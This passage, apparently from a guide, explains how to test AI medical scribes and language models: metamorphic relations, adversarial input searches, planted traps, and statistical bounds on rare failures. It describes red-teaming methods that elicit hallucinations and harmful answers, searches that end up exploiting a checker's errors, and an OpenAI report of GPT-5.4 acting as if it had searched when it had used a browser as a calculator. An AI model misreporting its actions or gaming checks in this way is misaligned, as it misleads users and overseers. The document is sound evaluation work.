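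They measured how much each word depended on its own stretch of audio. For a word made of K tokens b₁ to b_K, with original audio x and edited audio x̃, the measure is:

contribution = (1/K) × Σ [ log p(bₜ | earlier words, x) − log p(bₜ | earlier words, x̃) ]

The sum runs over the word's tokens. The researchers gave the model the correct earlier words in both runs, so only the audio differed. They called the contribution high if the geometric mean of the word's token probabilities was more than twice as high with the original audio as with the edited audio.

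Depending on the system, 33.1% to 48.7% of the correctly transcribed single words fell below this threshold. When the systems transcribed the edited recordings freely, they still wrote 69.3% to 96.1% of the words and phrases with a low contribution, depending on the system and collection, and 2.5% to 17.3% of those with a high contribution.

Ordinary accuracy did not predict this. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average word error rate, 5.2%, but 43.7% of its correct words had a low contribution. A system can transcribe clear speech very well and still fill gaps with inaudible words.

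That isn't always a serious fault. Many of the restored words may be ones like "of", which any listener could fill in. The researchers also caution that a low contribution doesn't prove that a word came from the surrounding text alone, because the sounds on either side may carry traces of it. But a scribe that restores "no" before "allergies", or a number before "milligrams", has invented a clinical fact.

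The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, which vendors rarely provide. A clinic can run a simpler version by silencing a drug name in 100 recordings and counting how many transcripts still contain it.

### Relations that test facts

Some metamorphic tests check for false statements instead of unsupported ones. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called MetaQA. The model answers a question, then produces several rewordings and negations of its answer. In separate queries, the same model judges whether each one is true. It should accept the rewordings and reject the negations. Each wrong verdict scores 1 and each "not sure" scores 0.5. If the average is at least 0.5, MetaQA marks the answer as a hallucination.

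Yang and colleagues used 1,582 general-knowledge questions to compare MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question repeatedly and looks for disagreement in the answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an older model, averaged over three sets of questions.

| | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false answers flagged | 50.4% | 30.6% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 69.9% | 62.5% |

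In one legal example, the model gave much the same false answer nearly every time, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a low hallucination score of 0.1. MetaQA gave it 1.0 because the model rejected rewordings of its own answer. Asking about a claim in a different way can therefore expose errors that repeating the question misses, although MetaQA still missed half of them.

MetaQA needs a different scoring rule to test the source requirement. Suppose the model is asked, from the recording alone, whether the patient said she had no allergies and whether she said she had one. If nobody mentioned allergies, the right answer to both questions is no. With equal numbers of rewordings and negations, MetaQA would give the invented statement a score of exactly 0.5, so one wrong answer could decide the result. A better rule for the scribe is to flag any claim whose rewordings the model rejects, whatever it answers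 about the negations.

*Drowzee* (2024) describes a method that takes facts from a knowledge database, derives new ones by logical rules and turns them into questions. The model must answer "yes" to questions that agree with the derived facts and "no" to those that contradict them. Each question has a definite right answer, so the method doesn't rely on the model's own verdicts. However, it tests facts about the world rather than what a patient said.

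Retrieval-based systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request, usually by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and the model writes its answer from those passages. The search step needs its own metamorphic relations, and *MeTMaP* (2024) defines eight. The tester starts with one sentence, then makes a second with the same meaning and a third with similar wording but a contradictory meaning, for example by swapping two words. The search should match the first sentence more closely to the second than to the third.

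For a scribe that searches patient records, "aspirin was stopped and clopidogrel started" should not match "clopidogrel was stopped and aspirin started". If it does, the scribe may write a note that agrees with the wrong passage. A tester can also apply the deletion relation to the whole system by removing the only record that supports a claim. The claim must then disappear from the answer, even if the model could guess it.

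### Where the relations fail

Comparing outputs is worst at detecting the inventions that an AI scribe makes most consistently. Suppose the scribe invents an allergy statement with probability p on each run, whether or not the tester has padded the recording. Comparing two notes reveals the invention only if it appears in exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if the runs are independent. This probability is 50% if p is 0.5, 18% if p is 0.9, and zero if the scribe always invents the statement.

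Testers can remedy this by using relations that require the output to change. Deleting the allergy exchange catches a scribe that always writes "No known drug allergies". So does changing the exchange so that the patient says she is allergic to penicillin, unless the scribe uses its stock statement only when nobody mentions allergies. These tests take more work because somebody has to decide which claims to target, then find or record consultations that contain them. They also find only the inventions that the tester thought of, so someone still has to check at least a sample of notes against their recordings to find others.

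For Cho and colleagues, the most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered more than the tester intended. In one test, a program that added spelling mistakes turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile", which may no longer be the same question. Deleting "I stopped taking it" from a recorded consultation could likewise suggest that the patient still takes ibuprofen, and a note that said so would be faithful to the changed recording.

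Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms, because the fault is in the changed text, which stays the same in every run. Cho and colleagues reran their failing tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty change, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of the genuine faults.

A person therefore has to listen to each changed recording, or at least read its transcript, before the clinic uses it. That may take several minutes per recording, but the clinic can reuse the approved pairs for every product and update. Terragni suggests tracking the failure rate each time the model or its instructions change. Some false alarms matter less in this comparison, because the same faulty pairs are likely to fail before and after an update.

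Random differences between outputs can make a test fail even when the input stays the same. One relation in Cho and colleagues' study left the input unchanged and still failed in 10% of tests. Another, which added an irrelevant sentence at the end and is the nearest equivalent of padding, failed in 11%. The two relations covered slightly different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the extra sentence caused most of the failures.

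Turning off random sampling reduces variation in outputs, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the software and hardware running the model can still cause some.

A tester can instead run the original recording several times and use the differences among those notes as a baseline. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 10% baseline with reasonable confidence takes about 200 runs of each version. Even with only ten runs per recording, 50 consultations, each with an original and three changed versions, produce 2,000 notes. Software can compare most of these, but matching claims in differently worded notes is prone to the same errors as any other automatic check.

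The tester needs the baseline only to find out whether padding caused an invention. If the note from a padded consultation lists an allergy that nobody mentioned, the scribe has broken the source requirement, even if it might have made the same error without the padding.

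## Adversarial input generation: searching for failures

An AI medical scribe may invent an allergy only in conversations that no tester thought to record. Adversarial input generation looks for such conversations by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next inputs. The original fuzzing programs also produced many inputs automatically, but they chose characters at random, without using earlier results.

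### The search loop

A clinic could search for consultations in which its scribe invents an allergy statement like this:

1. A language model writes 20 variations of the knee consultation, none of which mentions allergies. In one, the patient corrects herself. In another, the doctor asks two questions at once. Synthetic voices record them.
2. The scribe writes five notes for each recording.
3. A checker compares every note with its recording and flags unsupported statements. A recording's score is the share of its notes that the checker flags.
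4. The clinic keeps the few recordings with the highest scores, and the language model varies those to make the next 20.
5. The search stops when it has used up its budget. Ten rounds produce 1,000 notes.

A clinician who tries out awkward conversations and returns to the ones that produced bad notes is doing the same search by hand.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the search tries to solve this problem:

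maximise P( y ∈ B(x) ) over all inputs x in R

Here B(x) is again the set of forbidden outputs, and R is the set of realistic inputs. The violation rate averages this probability over ordinary use, whereas the search looks for the input where it is highest. The share of tried inputs that produce failures therefore does not estimate how often the system fails in practice.

The clinic can't observe the probability, only a few notes per recording, so some recordings will show many violations by chance. Suppose it tries 200 variations ten times each, and the scribe's true violation rate is 5% on all of them. There is a 90% chance that at least one variation will show three or more violations in its ten notes. The clinic should rerun the recordings that showed the most violations and report only the new results.

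Rare failures cause the opposite difficulty. If the scribe invents an allergy in one note per 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that the first 100 notes will contain no invented allergies, in which case the clinic will have no reason to prefer one variation over another. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can use a finer score, because they can see when a forbidden sentence has become more likely even if the model hasn't yet written it.

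### Which inputs count as realistic

Without a limit on the inputs, a search will often find something that no user would send. *SECA* (Liang, Peng et al., 2025) illustrates this with the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" A search could make a model answer wrongly by adding gibberish, telling it to respond falsely, or changing 2p to 3p. None of these shows that the model would answer wrongly if a user asked the same question in other words, such as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

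The table applies the same distinctions to the knee consultation.

| Change to the recording | The new note includes | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| The patient says "a fortnight" instead of "two weeks" | "No known drug allergies" | An ordinary patient could trigger the invention |
| Nonsense syllables follow every sentence | "No known drug allergies" | The scribe can invent the statement, but hardly any consultation sounds like this |
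| The doctor adds "Put no allergies, I haven't asked" | "No known drug allergies" | The scribe obeyed a bad instruction |
| The patient says that her right knee hurts | "Right knee pain" | Nothing is wrong, because the recording supports the note |

Only the first result clearly counts against the clinic's example requirement, which covers recordings of its own consultations in which nobody is trying to mislead the tool. A company whose users include people who want to trick its system would need a wider set R, so the second and third results would matter too.

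Liang and colleagues allow only rewordings that keep the meaning of the original. This also makes checking easier, because the set of forbidden notes stays the same and the clinic can reuse one list of facts for every variation. But the search is limited to versions of the original conversation, so rewording the knee consultation will not reveal that a scribe invents physical examinations after telephone calls.

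### Rewording exam questions

Liang and colleagues' search starts with a multiple-choice question x₀ that the model gets right, and picks the most likely wrong answer y* as its target. It then tries to solve:

maximise log P( y* | x ), where x means the same as x₀ and reads like natural language

In each round, one language model proposes rewordings. The program keeps those that make the wrong answer more likely than the best rewording so far, and a stronger model checks whether they still mean the same as the original. The most effective ones go into the next round. The search ends when the wrong answer is likely enough or the rounds run out.

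The researchers used 347 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, keeping only those for which all their target models favoured the right answer. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that another model judged false or unfaithful to the question. The table gives the share of questions with at least one success in 30 attempts, for three of the seven models they tested, all of which are now old.

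| | Original wording | Rewordings found by the search | Search that swaps single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

The first column shows how often repeating a question unchanged was enough to find a failure. Llama 3 8B favoured the right answer to every question, yet it failed at least once in 30 attempts on nearly two-thirds of them. The search raised that share by 18 percentage points. It made more difference to Qwen2.5 7B, which rarely failed on the original wording. Swapping single tokens found fewer failures than leaving the question unchanged, and it produced mostly gibberish.

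The successful rewordings tended to be longer and use more varied vocabulary than the originals. A clinic might therefore have reason to start its own search with talkative patients, although exam questions are very different from consultations.

Most of the errors were false statements about the world, so the experiment provides little evidence about the source requirement. The researchers list summarisation among the tasks to try next. Published searches for unsupported content in summaries or transcripts still appear rare.

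### Rewording questions about documents

The source requirement does apply to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) adapted several search methods to this task in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They reworded the question but left the documents unchanged, so the retrieval step could not have caused a bad answer.

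They tested five open models and five commercial ones, mostly small, on three collections of at most 100 questions each. The table shows results for the commercial models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, under a version of Liang and colleagues' search that uses only the model's answers. The last column gives the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful after rewording. Each range runs from the lowest model's result to the highest.

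| Documents | Faithful answers to the original questions | Answers that the search turned unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 100% | 10% to 40% |
| Long financial documents | 94% to 100% | 16% to 51% |
| Passages that are deliberately false | 72% to 92% | 47% to 70% |

The false passages test whether a model answers from its source or from its prior knowledge. An answer that contradicts the passage breaks the source requirement even if it is true. GPT-5-mini did worst on these passages, answering 72% of the original questions faithfully but only 22% after the search.

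Far fewer of these failures were invented content than the word "hallucination" suggests. The researchers had a language model sort the successful attacks by type, and an answer could belong to more than one type. Depending on the search method, only 6% to 20% contained unsupported or fabricated material. Between 23% and 56% were abstentions, in which the model refused, hedged or claimed to lack the information. Much of the rest were misreadings of the documents and invalid inferences, and both can also break the source requirement.

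The researchers found abstentions partly because they searched for them. Several of the methods they used on open models looked for questions that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. When the documents contain the answer, that reply fails a positive requirement but invents nothing. A clinic that copied this design would find consultations for which its scribe writes too little. To find invented allergies, it would need a score that rises when the scribe invents something.

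Sharma and colleagues left out larger reasoning models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that these may do better. Among the models they tested, they saw no general link between size and resistance to the search.

### When the search finds the checker's mistakes

The loop maximises the share of outputs that the checker flags, including false alarms, rather than the violation rate itself. The search can raise that share by finding inputs on which the scribe invents more or inputs on which the checker is more often wrong, and the two can't be told apart from the scores.

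For example, a patient says she takes "water tablets" and the scribe writes "diuretic". The clinic permits this because the two mean the same, but the checker flags it as unsupported. The recording gets a high score, so the language model generates 20 more patients who use everyday names for their medicines. After a few rounds, the recordings at the top of the list may all have correct notes, while a recording that led the scribe to invent something has dropped off the list because the checker flagged only two of its five notes.

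A checker's average accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the results of a search. It might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary notes, but the search repeatedly finds the kinds of notes that the checker gets wrong.

The check on realism has the same weakness. Liang and colleagues report that none of their final rewordings changed the meaning of the question, but they measured this with the same model that had approved the rewordings during the search, so the result was almost guaranteed. Two people reviewed a sample of the model's verdicts, and one disagreed with 23% of its approvals and the other with 32%. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been reasonable answers to a changed question. The search could favour such rewordings, since changing the question is an easy way to make a different answer more likely.

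Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 random examples from their experiments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the AI judge was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer was a hallucination, and 0.64 and 0.68 on whether two questions meant the same thing. This is fairly good, but it only measures how the judge performs in general. Checking a sample of only the successful attacks would have shown directly how many were real.

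The simplest remedy is for clinicians to compare the highest-scoring notes with their recordings before anyone counts them as failures. They should also see some unflagged notes, without knowing which are which, because the clinicians in Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes accepted nearly every candidate error they were shown. Reviewing after each round, rather than only at the end, lets the clinic correct the checker before false alarms about water tablets use up the rest of the budget.

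A second checker can reduce the number of notes the clinicians have to read. Suppose 20 of the 100 highest-scoring notes contain real inventions. If the second checker confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, the clinicians have 26 notes to read, 18 with real inventions and eight false alarms. The second checker helps only if its mistakes differ from the first checker's. A copy of the same model with the same instruction would probably confirm most of the false alarms. The clinic should also keep the second checker out of the search, because searching with both scores would favor notes that fool both checkers.

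None of this helps with invented statements that the first checker misses. If the checker treats "No known drug allergies" as harmless standard wording, recordings that produce the statement score zero and the search moves away from them. Clinicians therefore need to read some low-scoring notes too.

### Traps that testers plant

Testers can rely less on a general checker if they design a test around a specific statement that the output must not contain. In an adversarial version of the knee consultation, the doctor asks "Any allergies?", the telephone rings, and the conversation moves on without an answer. The note must not state whether the patient has allergies, so the tester can look for that one statement.

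Omar and colleagues (2025) planted one invented detail in each of a set of clinical vignettes and tested several language models on them, with and without a warning in the prompt. They describe the models as "highly vulnerable". *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as not mimicking real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation.

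That objection is weaker for a scribe. Patients often get the name of a medicine wrong without meaning to mislead anyone, so a recording can mention a medicine that doesn't exist. The scribe is allowed to write down the wrong name, since that is what the patient said. But if it adds that the medicine is for high blood pressure when nobody said so, it has invented that detail.

The main weakness of traps is that the tester has to guess what the system will get wrong. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations with traps, using details that scribes tend to mishandle. One of the colleagues, who did not know about the traps, wrote ten more consultations. The table compares the resulting notes with those from the recorded consultations in the same audit.

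| Consultations | Notes | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded British consultations with actors as patients | 228 | 43.4% |
| Simulated American encounters | 180 | 28.3% |
| Written scenarios with traps | 120 | 18.3% |
| Written scenarios without planned traps | 37 | 13.5% |

Notes from the scenarios with traps failed less than half as often as notes from the British recordings. A buyer who tested the products only on these traps would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

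The traps may still have had some effect. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of written scenarios, where the notes with traps had more verified findings on average (0.475 per note against 0.297). But 37 notes from ten scenarios are too few to tell this difference from chance. Something else about the written scenarios probably made them easier overall. For example, invented dialogue may have fewer interruptions and half-finished answers than real speech.

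Few testers would think to write traps for some of the worst failures in the audit. A tester who writes traps about doses and allergies may not consider that a scribe could describe a physical examination in its note on a telephone call. It is therefore better to start a search with recordings of ordinary consultations, then add the traps and every real failure as further starting points.

### When the forbidden output is a crime

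A clinic can make its scribe invent an allergy in a test without harming anyone, but for a few negative requirements, producing the forbidden output is a criminal offence even in a test. In the UK, it is illegal to create or possess child sexual abuse material, including images made entirely by AI. A developer who searched for inputs that made an image model produce such material would commit the offence as soon as one worked.

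Developers therefore could not test directly whether their safeguards worked. Most relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release of 12 November 2025, set out a plan to let ministers authorise testers such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), dated the same day, explains that the change also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

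The plan is now law under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which came into force on 29 June 2026. These sections let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, but they do not authorise anyone themselves. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to breach those conditions, and provide for the authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn. Parliament must first approve the regulations in draft, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament.

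The government does not appear to have made any such regulations yet, so probably no one can use the defence. AISI expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is due to help the Home Office design the conditions, which are meant to stop illegal material from leaking and to protect the wellbeing of the researchers doing the testing.

Even once the scheme is running, most buyers of an image generator will not be able to check this requirement themselves. They will have to rely on an authorised tester's report, so they should ask which version of the model the tester examined, how long it searched and how it judged the results.

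## What it means when no test fails

Suppose the clinic picks 3,000 recordings at random, runs its scribe once on each, and finds no unsupported content in any note. The scribe could still invent something in the next note. The clinic can use the result to estimate a likely upper limit on how often that happens, but only under conditions that many real tests don't meet.

### The upper limit after zero failures

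Let p be the scribe's true violation rate. Each note is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent notes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean notes, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Bad notes per million at that limit |
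|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit means that a scribe with a rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean notes. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, and it isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. The clinic's example requirement uses this kind of confidence, so 299 clean notes are enough for its 1% limit on all forbidden statements, and about 3,000 are enough for its 0.1% limit on medication and allergies.

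Some researchers use a two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper limit of 26% after a run with no harmful outputs. By the exact two-sided formula, that limit corresponds to a run of only 12 outputs.

Good products often don't pass a test that allows no failures. A scribe with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the allowed maximum, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean notes. The clinic could instead allow at most one failure in about 4,750 notes. This gives the same 0.1% limit and raises that scribe's chance of passing to 31%. The clinic has to choose the rule before it sees any results.

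### What breaks the limit

The formula assumes that the notes are independent samples of the clinic's future work and that the checker misses nothing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies conventional software reliability methods to language models and explains how each assumption can fail.

The test recordings may differ from the consultations the scribe handles in use. Suppose 10% of the clinic's consultations are by telephone, but the test includes none. The scribe could invent a physical examination for every call, violating the rule in 10% of consultations, and still produce 3,000 clean notes in the test. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

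Even tests on real inputs can mislead if the test system differs from the live one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to predict the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, since superseded, the largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the test system and the live service, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

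Near-duplicate tests add less evidence than their number suggests. If the clinic runs 300 recordings ten times each, it gets 3,000 notes. But if all ten notes from a recording are always good or bad together, the 3,000 notes count as only 300 independent tests, and the upper limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. Usually the notes agree only partly, so the right limit is between the two. Having a language model reword ten consultations 300 times creates the same problem.

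A checker that misses violations raises the limit too. If it catches a share s of the bad notes, the chance that it flags any given note is p × s, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

With a checker that catches 80% of violations, 3,000 unflagged notes are consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.125%. Lowering that limit back to 0.1% takes about 3,750 unflagged notes. The 80% is also an estimate. If the clinic planted 50 false statements and the checker found 40, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would put the limit at about 0.15%. And if the checker accepts "No known drug allergies" as standard wording, it will miss that statement when the system invents it, no matter how many notes are tested.

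Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The simple formula would give a limit of 0.0004%, but they claimed a limit of 0.003%, about seven times as high, to allow for violations they might have missed. They assumed that their search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours.

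An update can also invalidate the result. For a language model service, Zhao counts any change to the model, standing instructions, sampling settings, document search, filters or routing as an update. A vendor who finds a bad note, fixes the scribe and adds new clean notes to the earlier count is combining tests of two different products.

The last condition is that nobody chooses which tests to count after seeing the results. A scribe with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 notes. If the vendor runs ten such tests and reports only the best, it has about a 40% chance of having a pass to report. Discarding a failed recording as "unrealistic" also makes a pass more likely.

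Registering the plan in advance makes such choices visible. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions and scoring rules before looking at the results. They later found two data errors, and correcting them weakened the evidence that their forecasts beat those from difficult prompts, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They published both figures and said that readers should not treat the corrected one as confirming their hypothesis.

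### Can testing show that a failure is extremely rare?

Engineers faced this question when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy running, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

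They also examined two possible ways around this. The first was to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed, since the failure rate should fall with each repair. They fitted a line to data from six programs and got estimates of 45,000 to 680,000 years to find the last bug that needed fixing. The second was to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. The required reliability is easy to calculate if the programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment can confirm that they do at such low failure rates.

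In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

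An AI scribe that writes clinical notes receives a recording every few minutes, and a vendor can run many copies at once, so producing three million test notes is feasible. Collecting the recordings and checking the notes is harder. A clinic with 200 consultations a day would need 15,000 working days, or about 60 years, to collect three million recordings. If a clinician took five minutes to check each note, the checking would take 250,000 hours. An automatic checker that wrongly flagged one clean note in 10,000 would leave clinicians only about 300 false alarms to review, but they would still need to know how many violations it missed.

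Another reply is to rely on more than testing. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) agreed that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a program was in use, but they thought assessment methods were improving. Zhao suggests supplementing tests with evidence about the design, limits on the damage a failure can do, and monitoring in use.

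The clinic could also accept a higher rate of inventions from the scribe if a clinician reviewed every note. If the scribe's invention rate is 0.1% and the clinician catches 90% of inventions, the rate in the final record is 0.01%. But this has the same weakness as the voting programs. The 90% may have been measured on planted errors that are easy to spot, while the scribe's own inventions are often plausible statements that a busy clinician would approve.

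Finally, a developer can see the probability of each possible output of a language model, which Butler and Finelli's testers could not do for a flight controller. Several newer methods use these probabilities to study failures that ordinary testing would almost never produce.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the "elicitation probability" of an input, which is the chance that the model's output on it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two recordings can both produce a clean note on the first run even if one has an elicitation probability of 10% and the other of one in a billion. Applied to the scribe, the method would work like this:

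1. Draw 1,000 recordings from the clinic's ordinary work and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of recordings that score at least as high, which is 1/1,000 for the highest, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/100,000 and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 recordings.

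The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. Using the line is justified only if the highest scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution and the 1,000 recordings include enough extreme cases to reveal it. The later recordings must also come from the same distribution as the first.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all now old. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

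To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence. For the scribe, that would mean measuring the probability of the exact words "No known drug allergies" and missing "Allergies: none". In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But this version needs some failures. If 1,000 recordings produce no bad notes in 100 runs each, there are no points to fit the line to.

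### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure more common on purpose, then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to one input at a time. They first collect examples of harmful and harmless answers and compute the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding this difference back while the model runs makes harmful answers more likely. They sample k answers from the altered model, have a checker judge each one, and calculate:

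estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Here h(yᵢ) is 1 if the checker flags answer yᵢ and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and q is the altered model's.

Suppose the altered scribe invents an allergy statement in 50 of 500 notes, and the original scribe is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those notes. The original scribe's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary testing would take about 10,000 notes, on average, to find one such failure.

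The tester needs access to the model's internals, which a clinic buying a commercial scribe won't have. The altered model must also produce every important kind of failure. If it writes "No known drug allergies" but almost never "Allergies: none", the second version will be missing from the sample and the estimate will be too low, and the tester will have no sign of the error.

Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling estimates with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 harmful requests, using five open models. The estimates generally agreed, although importance sampling needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In a smaller test on hallucination, with 20 leading questions and two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. They left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no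 harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures.

Repeated sampling also showed that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer that request safely. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

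Small changes in wording mattered even more. The estimated chance that a model called Phi-4 would comply with one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for the knee consultation could therefore be useless when another patient describes the same complaint in different words, so a clinic would need estimates for many recordings.

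*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method on events as rare as one in a billion. The method retrains the model to make the event more likely, which requires no examples of it. The paper measures the method's error on more than 300 events whose probabilities can be worked out independently, such as whether certain tokens appear. On GPT-2 Small, a very old model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16. That is impressive at such low rates, but an invented diagnosis is much harder to define than the presence of a token.

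A tester can also use importance sampling on the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes learning which inputs are likely to cause failures, testing more of those and reweighting the results. The relative standard error was about 1% for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can estimate the chance of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this for excessively long answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If one prompt in ten produces more than 500 words, and one in ten of those produces more than 2,000, the chance of more than 2,000 is one in 100. Their method keeps the prompts that pass each threshold and varies them to estimate the next step. It needed as few as 200 answers per estimate. But it generates its prompts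 from an artificial distribution, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. It also needs a score that rises gradually, so it doesn't suit yes-or-no failures such as whether a note contains an invented allergy.

### Guaranteed bounds and certificates

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and a program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Whenever the checker judges an unfinished answer harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total. Exploring the remaining branches could only increase the total, so the true probability can't be below it if the checker is right.

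In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small older model, the program proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least six in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The true chance could be anywhere between these figures, and the researchers didn't know it, so the test can't show how close the lower bound came. A lower bound can prove that a system exceeds a permitted rate of harmful answers, but it can't prove that the system stays within that rate.

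The method also requires that a harmful beginning stay harmful whatever follows. This isn't always true of a scribe's note, where a history of diabetes may turn out to be the mother's. The program would therefore have to wait until the end of each statement before adding to the total.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) certify a model's behavior over many inputs using *Lumos*, a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. The tester specifies the possible elements of a prompt, how they can combine and how likely each is. The program draws independent prompts, a checker judges the responses, and a standard formula turns the number of failures into a confidence interval for the failure rate. The researchers used Lumos to show that Qwen-VL, an older model that interprets images, gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in simulated driving scenes with a right turn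 in the rain.

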